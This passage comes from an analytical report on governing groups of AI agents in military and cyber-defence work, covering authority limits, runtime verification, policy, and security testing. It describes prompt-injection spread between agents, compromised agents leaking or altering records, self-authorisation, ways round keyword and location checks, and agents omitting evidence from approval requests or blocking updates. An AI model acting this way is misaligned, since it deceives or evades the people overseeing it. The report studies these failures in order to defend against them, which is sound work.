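which means when p is above one in six. In the earlier example only 90 of 1,090 alerts were real, or 8 per cent, so the agent should ask. If the detector raised only a tenth as many false alarms, 90 of 190 alerts would be real, or 47 per cent, and the office could consider moving server shutdowns to "act unless stopped". The level thus depends on measured accuracy, and the office has to review it when the detector or the model changes. In the perimeter-defence simulation, for example, a cheap model did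 much worse once it had more say over its bids.

According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon's September 2026 software guidance requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety.

### How delegation widens authority

Delegation can bypass these levels even if nobody changes the table. Suppose agent A may only read logs, agent B may isolate laptops, and agent C, which belongs to the maintenance office, may shut down servers to install updates. A detects signs of an intruder on server 12 and sends B a request to contain it. B cannot act on servers, so it passes the request to C, which shuts the server down. Each agent used only a permission it held, but A's finding led to a server shutdown that nobody approved.

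If each agent checks only whether it has permission to do what it is asked, any agent that can send a message can, in effect, use the whole group's permissions.

The remedy is to attach a grant of authority to the task. If G is the set of actions the duty officer granted for this task and Pᵢ is the set of permissions agent i holds, then for this task the agent may take only the actions in both sets:

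Aᵢ = G ∩ Pᵢ

An agent that passes the task on may remove actions from G, the set of granted actions, but may not add any. If the officer granted reading logs and isolating laptops, agent A can read logs and agent B can isolate laptops. Agent C can do nothing because the grant does not include shutting down servers, so that request has to go to a person.

An agent that passes on a grant also needs to divide any numerical limit in it. If A holds a grant to isolate five laptops and sends copies to three agents, they can isolate 15 between them. A should instead split the five, perhaps into two, two and one. The office can also cap the number of times a task may change hands and give each grant an expiry time. Narrow grants also leave less for an adversary to misuse.

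None of this works if agents can grant themselves permission. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) reports this fault in the researchers' own simulated system. Their agent needed authorisation to release a casualty's medical record, but it also had access to the tool that issued authorisations, so it could authorise itself. The researchers fixed this by recording who issued each authorisation and accepting only those from someone other than the agent. In a group of agents, the rule has to reject authorisations from every member, or two agents could authorise each other.

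### Checking each action before it happens

An agent trained to ask before acting can become less likely to ask when its tools change, as happened with the small office model described earlier. Kekatos and colleagues instead placed separate software between a single agent and its tools that can block an action regardless of the model's output.

Their main example is an agent that arranges medical evacuations. It obtains the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo list and sends the aircraft across. Each step is permissible by itself, but the free text of the amended list mentions ammunition, and an aircraft carrying ammunition may not display the medical marking. To refuse the crossing, the software has to track the aircraft's location, keep a record that it still has the marking and read the free text.

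The software therefore checks where each proposed action would take place, its order and timing, and the meaning of any text it involves. The check on place uses one map for both geography and computer networks. The map shows landing zones linked by distances in kilometres, and computers linked by the channels through which files can travel. If the agent tries to open a channel that would give an unauthorised partner access to a medical record, the software blocks the attempt before the record moves.

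Each check returns a verdict of satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated or violated. The "presumably" verdicts are for cases that rest on a guess about the text. If checks return different verdicts, the most serious one applies. The software first tries the action on a copy of the simulated world, and carries it out only if the verdict allows. An operator can set the software to refuse all presumed violations or to "ask first" by referring them to a person.

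The researchers wrote nine attacks and nine harmless sequences for medical evacuation, and equivalent sets for supply convoys. The results were the same in both settings, which is to be expected because the sets were built to match.

| Checks in use | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Each action judged without its history | 67% | 33% |
| One of place, timing or text | 78% | 0% |
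| Two of the three | 33–56% | 0% |
| All three, with presumed violations referred to a person | 11% | 0% |
| All three, with presumed violations refused | 0% | 0% |

The 11 per cent is one of the nine attacks, which the software referred to an operator. The full set of checks missed none of the nine, but that is too few to establish a miss rate of zero, since the 95 per cent interval reaches 30 per cent. In 400 randomised sequences per setting, the full set again missed no attack and refused no harmless sequence, which lowers the upper limit for missed attacks to 1.8 per cent. However, the researchers wrote both the rules and the attacks, so an outsider's attacks might succeed.

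To measure how the checks affected the mission, they ran a scripted planner through 400 evacuations. The planner had the travel times but not the rules on releasing records. Without the checks, it delivered the record in every episode but broke a rule in 77 per cent of them. With the checks, it broke no rules and delivered the record in 85 per cent. The software refused at least one action in 308 episodes. In 248 of these, the planner still found a permitted way to deliver. In the other 60, it could reach no permitted hospital and abandoned the delivery. A commander may consider that too many failed deliveries in an emergency, but can then change the rule openly.

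Results were more mixed for the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, a small language model from 2024. When the researchers planted a malicious instruction, the model reached the forbidden outcome in 6 of 12 runs without the checks and in none of 12 with them. But the software interfered more with ordinary work, refusing an average of 4.6 actions in runs without a planted instruction, compared with 2.4 in runs with one.

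Three tools, which created, copied and summarised records, could also bypass the location check and place a record somewhere forbidden. The researchers closed these gaps and added a test that tries every such tool. The network-defence table therefore needs to list effects as well as commands, because a rule against the command "shut down" achieves little if the agent can cut the server's power.

This method cannot check some limits. Its rules cover only the present and the past, so they cannot express a duty such as "the casualty must reach a surgeon". The software can establish that a marked aircraft carries ammunition, but not whether someone meant to deceive the enemy, which the war crime of perfidy requires. It can confirm that an officer authorised a strike within the last hour, but not that the expected harm to civilians is acceptable. It checks text against a fixed list of words, which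 a paraphrase would evade. The study used only one agent, so it does not show how to check a rule that several agents break together.

### When the agent decides whether to consult a person

Software can recognise a command to shut down a server and make the agent ask for approval first. An agent that combines sensor reports often has no such fixed trigger, so it decides for itself whether its evidence is good enough or a person should review it. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that an agent that makes this decision has already taken over part of the human judgement in the kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it).

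In her example, an agent remembers that tree shade once made an enemy vehicle look a different colour. When it meets a similar vehicle, it accepts lower confidence or sends another sensor without asking the operator. A written rule about when to ask may not help if a language model interprets it, because the model then decides whether the rule's conditions apply. The agent also breaks the commander's order into smaller goals and reorders them as the situation changes, so it carries out its own version of the order.

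Davidovic argues that human judgement should at least be a key part of the explanation for a strike, although proposals for governing military AI disagree about why it matters. In her view, the purpose of the operation and the data that identified the target mostly explain why a force struck that target and not another, so if agents interpret the purpose and select the data, human judgement explains very little. She concludes that forces cannot justifiably use such agents to combine data or manage battles in lethal operations, now or in the foreseeable future.

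A person who approves a strike can still be misled by what an agent leaves out. Davidovic compares this to a police officer who tells a prosecutor that the accused was nearby and owned the right type of gun, but omits a video that supports his alibi. The prosecutor signs the papers, but she charges an innocent man because of what the officer left out. A network-defence agent could mislead someone in the same way while following a rule to ask first. It could show the duty officer three suspicious log entries and omit a fourth showing that the traffic was a scheduled backup.

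She also argues that the judgement of designers and testers is not enough, because it is too remote from the outcome when an agent keeps revising its plan. Live supervision fails in her view because the agent processes too much for a person to follow, so the supervisor would need other AI tools that also interpret what they see. *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* (Project Ploughshares, 2025) raises a similar doubt about an operator who approves a target without being able to understand the system's reasoning.

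Davidovic's argument is strong on the selection of evidence. But human staff officers also choose what a commander sees, so the argument depends on a difference between human and software selectors. There is one, because when an officer leaves something out, a person's judgement still explains the result. How much this matters depends on the system's design. The agent has less control over what the operator knows if the operator can open the original records and a fixed program always attaches certain ones. Davidovic also writes partly about systems that may not exist yet. She finds no public evidence that her main example, Anduril's battle-management product Lattice, runs on language-model agents.

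She rejects a ban as unrealistic and calls for better testing, limits on how far human judgement may be from the outcome, and control code that no language model interprets. The software of Kekatos and colleagues is an example of such code. It can make an agent ask before taking a listed action, but it cannot supply any evidence the agent leaves out of its question.

### The reply from mission command

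Armed forces have long let subordinates decide when to call their commander. Under mission command, the commander plans centrally, states the intent and leaves subordinates to carry it out, even when they are cut off. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, an essay in War on the Rocks, proposes treating agents the same way. Commanders would qualify agents on real missions, run them on models their own units control and "own every authority and risk".

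On this view, Davidovic has described ordinary delegation. A platoon leader also chooses which scouts to send and which reports to pass on, and the colonel is still considered to be in command. The essay's author, who has served as an enlisted airman and an officer, applies the idea at home, using dozens of agents to look for underpriced computer hardware. This shows that agents can follow a stated intent in a purchasing task where mistakes cost money, but it is little evidence of how they would perform in lethal operations.

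The analogy holds for much of the commander's work. A commander cannot watch everything either kind of subordinate does, and has to state a goal, set limits and decide what each may do when the radio fails. Qualifying subordinates for one task at a time also makes sense for both kinds.

The essay is weaker on what a qualification proves, because an agent that passes a hard test may still fail an easy task. A lieutenant who can plan a night patrol can be expected to manage a simple errand, but the essay itself cites results in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six and twice failed a ten-second task that a much older model had solved. A supplier can also replace an agent's model overnight, whereas a commander has months to get to know a lieutenant. Ten agents running on one model may all make the same mistake, which is less likely with ten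 lieutenants because they tend to make different ones.

The analogy fails most clearly on responsibility. A human subordinate can refuse an unlawful order and answer for obeying it. The essay accepts that responsibility does not pass to an agent, so it places all the risk on the commander. But accepting the risk does not supply the judgement that Davidovic finds missing, because a commander who trusts an agent to choose targets has judged only the agent and still knows nothing about the particular building it chooses.

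Judging the agent may be enough when the action is isolating a laptop, since the worst result is an interrupted working day. But the law requires someone to weigh the particular circumstances before an attack on people, and the mission-command reply leaves unclear who will do that when the agent has selected the facts.

### American policy and the law of armed conflict

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. According to AGORA, it also requires testing and that people be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways. Breaking Defense reported that a Pentagon official told reporters the directive bans no particular weapon and does not cover early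 research. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. No updated text appears to be public, so outsiders can still consult only the 2023 version. The memorandum holds commanders accountable and requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. An agent allowed to "act unless stopped" would meet that standard without anyone approving its actions beforehand.

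Targeting doctrine is moving the same way. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a report by Bloomberg News, states that the US military revised its doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it. The new text describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". On the four levels, that would be a step from "ask first" to "act unless stopped". The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

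Directive 3000.09 does not cover agents that only analyse information, although Davidovic argues that they can determine who is attacked. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the kill chain itself as a weapon system, which would bring much of this software under the rules for weapons.

The law of armed conflict applies whatever the technology. The rule of distinction allows attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and the rule of precautions requires feasible steps to verify targets and spare civilians. None of these rules refers to agents, so states dispute whether they are enough. According to a draft under negotiation at the United Nations in December 2025, quoted by Davidovic, "context-appropriate human judgment and control is needed"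 for autonomous weapons to comply with these rules.

In July 2026, a Russian drone strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia killed three civilians. People directed the drone to the station, but its software then appears to have picked out the propane tanks, according to an investigation by *The New York Times* that Outlook India describes. When the choice of target is split this way, it is hard to say at which point someone should have weighed the harm.

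### The November 2026 weapons conference

States tried to settle part of this question in Geneva, at the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. The conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, gave government experts a two-year mandate to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. According to Anews, the experts will also recommend its legal form, so the conference has not decided whether it will be binding.

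The United States and Russia opposed a firmer commitment. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that both want more freedom to develop such weapons, and that advocacy groups blame Russia most for years of obstruction. The best argument for the American position is that a treaty some powers ignored would put the others at a disadvantage. This holds if the June memorandum is right that competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight, and if the new targeting doctrine is right to suggest that their advances and the speed of war may require fully autonomous systems.

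A much larger group of states, 163 by the Red Cross's count, called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee resolution in October. Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules, but the convention decides by consensus, so any one party can block a decision. The convention has only 128 parties, so at least 35 of the 163 states do not belong to it. Supporters could seek a treaty elsewhere, though the main military powers might then stay out.

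The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restricts all others. Its definition covers weapons that operate with humans out of the loop, so it does not necessarily include a system that uses AI only for navigation or intelligence analysis. The treaty might therefore not cover an agent that selects the evidence for a strike but leaves the final approval to a person.

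### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Without a treaty, some limits have come from suppliers, whose terms of use can add actions to the "never" level. In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Just Security connects the dispute to unclear definitions of autonomy. The government later ordered federal agencies to drop Anthropic's models, according to War on the Rocks. By the start of October, a US appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, according to a headline published beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

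The June memorandum made the government's side of the argument general policy. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that forces depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

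The government has a good argument that a unit cannot plan around a model its supplier may withdraw during an operation. It can also argue that elected leaders and the chain of command should decide which lawful uses are acceptable. Defenders of supplier limits can answer that the maker often knows best where its model fails, and that as long as states cannot agree on rules, a supplier's refusal is one of the few checks from outside the chain of command. However, a government can get around that check by turning to a company with looser terms.

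The dispute combines two powers that a contract can separate, the power to refuse in advance to sell a model for a certain use and the power to switch off a model already deployed. Refusal in advance leaves the buyer time to find another model, but the power to switch one off gives the supplier much more leverage over the force. An office that sets up a group of agents should record which of the agents' limits come from the law, which from its own command and which from the supplier, and should enforce its own limits in software it controls. If a dispute then forces the office to replace the model, it will need to test the new agents, but the rule against acting on an outsider's machine will still apply.

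## Securing the group against manipulated agents and messages

Limits on authority stop an agent from taking forbidden actions, but an adversary can still trick it into misusing the permitted ones. An agent allowed to isolate laptops will isolate the wrong ones if someone feeds it false alerts. Those alerts can come from outside the group or from another member.

### Why a group is easier to mislead

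A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and can mistake the material for instructions. Exploiting this weakness is called prompt injection. For example, someone who controls a shipping website could add a sentence telling any agent that reads the page to treat a certain vessel as cleared. If an analyst agent working alone follows that instruction, it gives one wrong answer. In a group of four, it also passes the claim to the other three, which receive it as another agent's finding without having seen the website.

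Every message between agents can carry an instruction in this way. Four agents that can all message one another have 12 one-way channels, and ten have 90.

Agents also tend to accept what other members send. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance it wrote with cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The guidance gives the example of a purchasing agent with wide access to finance systems, email and contracts. Other agents come to rely on it. An adversary who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow gains the agent's access, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took each step.

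Each agent added to the group brings its own passwords and permissions. If agents can delegate tasks to each other, an attacker who misleads one agent may be able to use another's access. For example, if the agent that reads the news is allowed to ask another agent to redirect a satellite, a sentence planted in a news report could move the satellite. Limits on what the first agent may request do not prevent this if the request falls within them.

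The table applies the main kinds of threat to the four analyst agents that watch a port.

| Threat | Example | How it might show in the traces |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading content from outside | A web page contains text addressed to agents | An agent takes a step unrelated to its task just after reading a document |
| Compromised agent | The agent for satellite reports leaves out one ship | Its reports keep contradicting independent sources |
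| False identity | An outsider sends messages in the name of the radio agent | One name is active on two machines at once |
| Spread from agent to agent | One misled agent passes the planted text to the next | The same odd request appears in one agent after another |

False identities are harder to notice when agents share passwords. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) points out that if 20 agents log in to a database with the same password, the log cannot show which one requested the salary records.

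### One compromised agent in four

Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026), in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition*, measured how far the harm from one compromised agent spreads. They used AgentNet, the system described earlier in which each agent does part of a task and passes on the rest, with tasks from HiddenBench, in which each agent holds facts that the others need. They trained groups of four agents on 20 tasks and tested them five times on each of 20 others. In each attack run, they compromised one agent chosen at random. That agent could send any message and withhold or delay tasks, but it could not forge messages from other agents.

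Without an attacker, the group running GPT-6.1 Sol answered 91 per cent of the tasks correctly, far more than the older models did in the original HiddenBench tests. The group running Qwen3.8, a model with 27 billion parameters, answered 38 per cent correctly.

The next table covers only runs in which the task reached the compromised agent. For wrong answers, it also counts only tasks that the group got right without an attacker.

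| What the compromised agent did | GPT-6.1 Sol | Qwen3.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the user a wrong answer itself | 100% failed | 100% failed |
| Got another agent to give a wrong answer | 86% failed | 91% failed |
| Passed on a wrong intermediate result | 46% failed | 86% failed |
| Altered the record of earlier work | 43% failed | 56% failed |
| Asked all the others for relevant past work | 93% leaked | 55% leaked |
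| Asked another agent for its standing instructions | 1% leaked | 33% leaked |

With GPT-6.1 Sol, the task reached the compromised agent in about 70 per cent of runs, so the 100 per cent in the first row means that the attack spoiled about 71 per cent of the tasks the group would otherwise have got right. A wrong intermediate result spoiled about 33 per cent of them (0.71 × 0.46), because later agents often reached the right answer anyway. They did so less often with Qwen3.8, but part of that difference may be run-to-run variation, since a model that is right only 38 per cent of the time will fail some tasks on a second attempt even without an attack.

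Other attacks aimed to waste time and money. With GPT-6.1 Sol, they multiplied the amount of text the agents had to read by up to 7.7, the number of hand-offs by up to 12 and the running time by up to 2.7.

The thefts may matter most to an intelligence service. One agent could collect most of the other three's relevant past work just by asking for it, which defeats the purpose of dividing information among them. A user would have had little reason to suspect a theft, because the thefts added at most 30 per cent to the running time and the group still answered 83 to 90 per cent of tasks correctly.

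One precaution is to stop agents from reading each other's memories. AgentNet's program originally let each agent read its neighbours' memories when deciding where to send a task. Laws and colleagues switched this off before the tests and found no measurable effect on accuracy.

### Signed records and an auditor

The defence that Laws and colleagues built combines digital signatures with an audit:

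1. The user signs the task, a list of the agents allowed to work on it and a deadline.
2. Each agent signs what it did and what remains to be done. It adds a hash of the previous message, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character.
3. The next agent checks the signatures, the fingerprints, the list and the deadline, and refuses the task if any check fails.
4. If the user suspects an attack, an auditor, which is another language model, reads the whole record and names the agent it considers responsible.

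Suppose agent 1 reports that a ship is in dry dock, and agent 2 signs a fingerprint of the report. If agent 3 then changes "in dry dock" to "at sea" before passing the report to agent 4, the text no longer matches the fingerprint and agent 4 rejects it.

These checks caught four of the 13 attacks every time, while the task was still running. All four altered either the user's task or the record of earlier work. The checks could narrow the blame only to two agents, because a broken signature may mean the sender sent a bad message or the receiver tampered with a good one. If a later failure implicates agents 3 and 4, and the next implicates agents 2 and 3, suspicion falls on agent 3.

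The other nine attacks did not invalidate any signatures. The auditor named the right agent in 83 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the attack. It was least accurate on wrong intermediate results, which look much like honest mistakes. Across all 13 attacks, the compromised agent was among those blamed 98 per cent of the time.

In normal work, the defence's signature checks add a delay that Laws and colleagues call negligible compared with the time the models need, which was about 45 seconds a task with GPT-6.1 Sol. An audit took about three seconds. The researchers did not report how many tasks a group under attack still completes with the defence on. When an agent refuses an altered record, it prevents a wrong answer, but the user may still not get a correct one.

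The 98 per cent figure also depends on knowing that an attack took place. The auditor was told in its prompt that exactly one agent was an adversary, and that it had to name one even if none stood out. If an office audited 100 tasks and a compromised agent had taken part in two of them, the auditor would accuse an innocent agent in each of the other 98 tasks. An office should therefore use the auditor only when other evidence points to an attack. The study also assumed that compromised agents do not work together.

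### How many liars a group can survive

An audit comes too late for drones that have to act together within seconds. They need a way to settle on the same report even while some members are lying. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), the computer scientists Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved that, if messages are unsigned, a group with f lying members needs at least

n ≥ 3f + 1

members in total. Four members can therefore tolerate one liar, seven can tolerate two and ten can tolerate three.

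Three members are too few if one of them may be lying. Suppose drone A tells B and C where a launcher is. B hears "site X" from A, but C tells B that A said "site Y". Either C is lying or A told them different things, and B can't tell which. If A is honest, B has to go to X, so B must believe A whenever A's and C's reports conflict. C must follow the same rule with A and B. If A is the liar and has told B "X" and C "Y", the two honest drones fly to different sites.

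A fourth drone solves the problem. B, C and D each tell the other two what A told them, and each follows the majority of the three versions it then has. If A honestly says "X" and D lies about it, B and C each have X, X and Y, and go to X. If A is the liar and tells B and C "X" but D "Y", all three honest drones have X, X and Y, so they go to X together, though they may find nothing there.

The same reasoning covers larger groups. If six members could tolerate two liars, three members could each simulate two of the six and so tolerate one liar, which is impossible.

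A group's size does not protect it unless its members also carry out the exchange. The perimeter-defence team with a lying member had four defenders but used no such procedure. Every message must also arrive, which nobody can guarantee under jamming.

Signatures remove the limit. If A signs its report, C cannot pass off a different one as A's without forging A's signature. If A signs two contradictory reports, B and C find out when they compare them. Lamport, Shostak and Pease showed that if nobody can forge signatures, the honest members can agree despite any number of liars.

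### Sincere agents that are wrong

A valid signature shows who sent a message and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the message is true. Suppose the agent that reads satellite reports receives a forged one and concludes from it that the launcher is at site X. The agent signs that conclusion, and the others relay it accurately. The whole group then agrees on the wrong site, even though the signatures and the agreement procedure have both worked as designed.

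The agents have to protect against this by checking the evidence behind each claim. If each agent attaches the origin of a claim, the others can see that "site X" rests on one report and look for a source that the same adversary is unlikely to control. If the need-to-know rule forbids naming the source, the agent can at least state how many independent sources it has.

The 3f + 1 rule also requires someone to choose f in advance. Doing so is reasonable if an adversary has to mislead the members one at a time, but a common-cause failure can mislead all of them together. In the table, an adversary has a 5 per cent chance of misleading each agent, independently of the others. The last column adds a flaw in their shared model that misleads every agent at once in 1 per cent of cases.

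| Members | Liars tolerated | Messages to agree on one report | Too many misled, independent | Too many misled, with shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 9 | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| 7 | 2 | 156 | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 3 | 3,609 | 0.1% | 1.1% |

Going from four members to ten nearly eliminates the independent risk, but no number of members brings the total below 1 per cent. The disguised intruders in the drone simulation exploited a shared weakness of this kind, since every defender ran the same model. Larger groups also have to exchange more messages. The message counts are for the original procedure without signatures. Later procedures need fewer messages, but a slow radio link would still limit the size of the group. Past four or seven members, it is probably better to spend the money on a different model or an independent sensor.

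### What the security frameworks cover

Offices usually check a system against a published framework, which lists risks and precautions. Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats to groups of agents, in nine categories. The Agentic Security Initiative of OWASP, an organisation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, scored highest overall, at 65.3 per cent. A generative AI toolkit from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office scored highest for system development and operation.

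The frameworks were weakest on agents that behave differently from one run to the next, averaging 1.23 on a three-point scale, and on data leaks, averaging 1.34. Nguyen and colleagues had expected at least 2. Five threats appeared in none of the frameworks.

The review gives OWASP 65.3 per cent but also concludes that no framework covers the majority of any category, so the figure does not mean that OWASP covers two thirds of the threats. The two findings are consistent if the scale runs from 1 to 3 and the percentage is the average score divided by 3. OWASP's average would then be 1.96, just under the expected minimum, and a framework that covered nothing would still score 33 per cent.

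The list of threats also has weaknesses. Nguyen and colleagues had a generative AI model propose about 1,700 threats, then reduced and grouped them, and they describe an initial review by one certified specialist. Only some of the threats have occurred in practice. The scores measure how closely each framework matches this list, so a framework with a low score might still prevent the most damaging attacks.

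The Model Context Protocol is a standard way of connecting agents to tools. *MCP-38* (2026), a separate list of threats to the protocol, similarly finds that OWASP's list for agents only partly covers those threats. For instance, a tool that changes its behaviour after someone has approved it falls under several of OWASP's headings but fits none of them exactly.

The review is more useful on how human approval can fail. Five agents working on one job may send five approval requests, and a person who receives hundreds a day starts to approve them unread. A request to "update customer record" may conceal a direct change to a live database. Some systems also approve a request automatically if nobody answers within a set time, so an adversary can submit one on a Friday evening, when a reply is less likely. An office should therefore switch off automatic approval. Each request should also list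 every step the other agents will take as a result.

### The allied agencies' advice

In their guidance of May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort the risks into five classes:

- Privilege: an agent has more access than its job requires, like a calendar program that can read everyone's meetings.
- Design and configuration: the system is set up badly, for example by checking an agent's permissions once at start-up and relying on that answer after they should have lapsed.
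- Behaviour: an agent reaches its goal in a way nobody wanted. Told to keep a server running as much as possible, it might block security updates to avoid restarts.
- Structure: a fault spreads through the connections between agents, as when one agent invents a result and the next ones build on it.
- Accountability: several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and their scattered logs make it hard to tell which decision caused it.

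The agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, only the access its task requires, and short-lived credentials for important actions. The designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when a person must approve an action. The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Approval by several agents adds little if they all run on the same model.

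The guidance is inconsistent about which tasks suit agents. Its introduction limits them to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but its conclusion tells organisations to begin with low-risk tasks and expand step by step. Taken literally, the introduction would rule out agents that defend a military network, while the conclusion would allow them once security practices and tests have matured.

The agencies also want a central service to check every request an agent makes while it runs. A decentralised group that has lost its link can't consult one. The closest substitute is a signed grant that the receiving agent checks for itself, like the list of allowed agents and the deadline in the defence by Laws and colleagues. Nobody can withdraw such a grant while the link is down, so its expiry time has to limit the damage. If a grant lasts ten minutes, an adversary who captures a drone can misuse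 the grant for at most ten minutes, but a drone that hasn't been captured and loses contact for half an hour has no authority to act for 20 minutes of that time.

The guidance rests on the agencies' experience and on invented scenarios, and it reports no measurements of how much each precaution helps.

### The Army's case for speed

US Army officials warn against delay. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said in October 2026 that potential fears must not keep the Army from fully embracing the technology. MeriTalk reports that he argued US defenders need the same tools as their adversaries, who might use the technology to do harm whatever rules the United States adopts. Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, a deputy chief of staff, said the Army still defends its network at human speed while its adversaries work at machine speed, according to TechRadar's *US Army’s AI agents are learning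 real cyber jobs*.

The officials' evidence is mostly about speed. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that Lieutenant General Eubank of Army Cyber Command said an agent can do in two days what takes a support officer six months. If so, the agent is about 90 times as fast, but Eubank did not say how accurate the work was or how long people took to check it. *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026), an Army Cyber Command article, quotes a captain as saying that a new tool lets one analyst do the work of many, again without a measurement.

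The Army already uses agents for more than low-risk, non-sensitive work. Its 17 units of agents scan the Pentagon's network every day, according to SC Media's *Army establishes new task force to explore AI in cyber command*, and Eubank lists attacking networks among the missions that agents support. The National Security Agency, which is in the same department as the Army, helped write the guidance.

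In practice the two sides are closer than their statements suggest. Ceder reports that a governance board at Army Cyber Command decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised, and TechRadar adds that each agent must pass a job qualification before its first mission. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026) reports that the Army required bidders for Project Griffin to provide adjustable confidence thresholds, a way to undo actions and a complete record of them. In the same article, Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, warned that vulnerable agents "roaming around" the network would leave it more exposed. He called the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face a "reality check".

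Pugh is right that delay is risky, since intruders will not wait for the standards to mature. But an adversary's use of agents does not justify giving defenders' agents wide access. A defender's agent makes its mistakes on the defender's own network, while an attacker whose agent makes a mistake usually loses only one attempt. Tools that speed up attacks on the network also let attackers target the agents guarding it more quickly.

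In October 2026 the Army launched Project Gatekeeper, which scans commercial software for vulnerabilities and can shorten a security evaluation from months to minutes, according to MeriTalk's *Army Launches Project Gatekeeper to Speed Commercial Software Cyber Reviews*. These faster reviews solve only part of the problem, because scanning the code will not reveal whether a language model follows an instruction planted in a log file.

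Whether rapid adoption saves money depends largely on how much access the agents get. In an invented example, faster responses would save the Army $40 million a year in damage from intrusions, but an adversary who took over agents with access to the whole network could cause $500 million in damage. Adoption would then save money only if the chance of a takeover stayed below 8 per cent a year. If narrow permissions capped the damage at $50 million but reduced the savings to $25 million, adoption would save money as long as the chance stayed below 50 per cent. Nobody yet knows the real chance of a takeover, and limiting access leaves much more room for error in estimating it. An office could let agents read logs and sort alerts soon, but wait for test results before letting them shut down servers.

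## Testing the group as a whole before use

An office can secure every agent and limit what each may do without knowing how the agents will behave together. Reid and colleagues of Australia's Gradient Institute write that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." Someone therefore has to test the whole group before use, with the members, links and access rules it will have in service.

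### Three valid plans that contradict one another

Richard and colleagues give an example from command and control, the work of directing military forces. A planning system passes parts of a campaign plan to three agents. One plans sustainment (fuel, supplies and repairs), one plans strikes and one plans intelligence collection. Each plan is sound by itself, but the three may be based on different assumptions about timing and positions. For instance, the sustainment plan might keep a brigade in port until day 3 to refuel, while the strike plan requires it to be across a river on day 2 and the collection plan sends drones to watch the crossing on day 4.

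Testing the agents one at a time does not reveal the fault, because it appears only when someone combines the plans. Staff officers used to notice such conflicts when they talked to each other. In the example, a coordinating agent has replaced those conversations, which removes that check. In a decentralised group, the three plans might not be combined anywhere until the brigade is due to move.

Engineers of ordinary software agree in advance on what one component will send another, so a tester can feed each component the inputs it will receive in service. But an agent writes its message only when the system runs, often in free text, and the next agent has to interpret it. If a tester gives the strike agent tidy fuel estimates written by a person, the tester will learn little from good results about how that agent will handle the estimates the sustainment agent actually writes.

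### The August 2026 study of military testing

Richard and colleagues screened 26 public documents, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, to find out how far existing test methods can handle this. They extracted 240 testing practices and held about a dozen interviews with specialists. They then examined each practice for assumptions about the system under test, and sorted the eight they found into four clusters. The examples in the table follow their scenarios.

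| Cluster | What testers usually assume | How agents can undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | Two orders to move a unit look alike, but one leaves the main attack unprotected |
| Specifiability | They know the inputs in advance | The agents choose which sensors to consult |
| Specifiability | The connected systems stay the same | A new ally joins with its own system and rules |
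| Stability | Repeated runs come from one stable process | Two staffs with the same problem receive different plans |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memory carried from one watch to the next alters behaviour, while the software version stays the same |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | Agents reorder priorities, and nobody can tell new intelligence from a misread order |
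| Composability | A tested member behaves the same way inside the group | Three valid plans contradict one another |
| Supervisability | A person can follow the system and intervene in time | Recommendations arrive faster than an officer can judge them |

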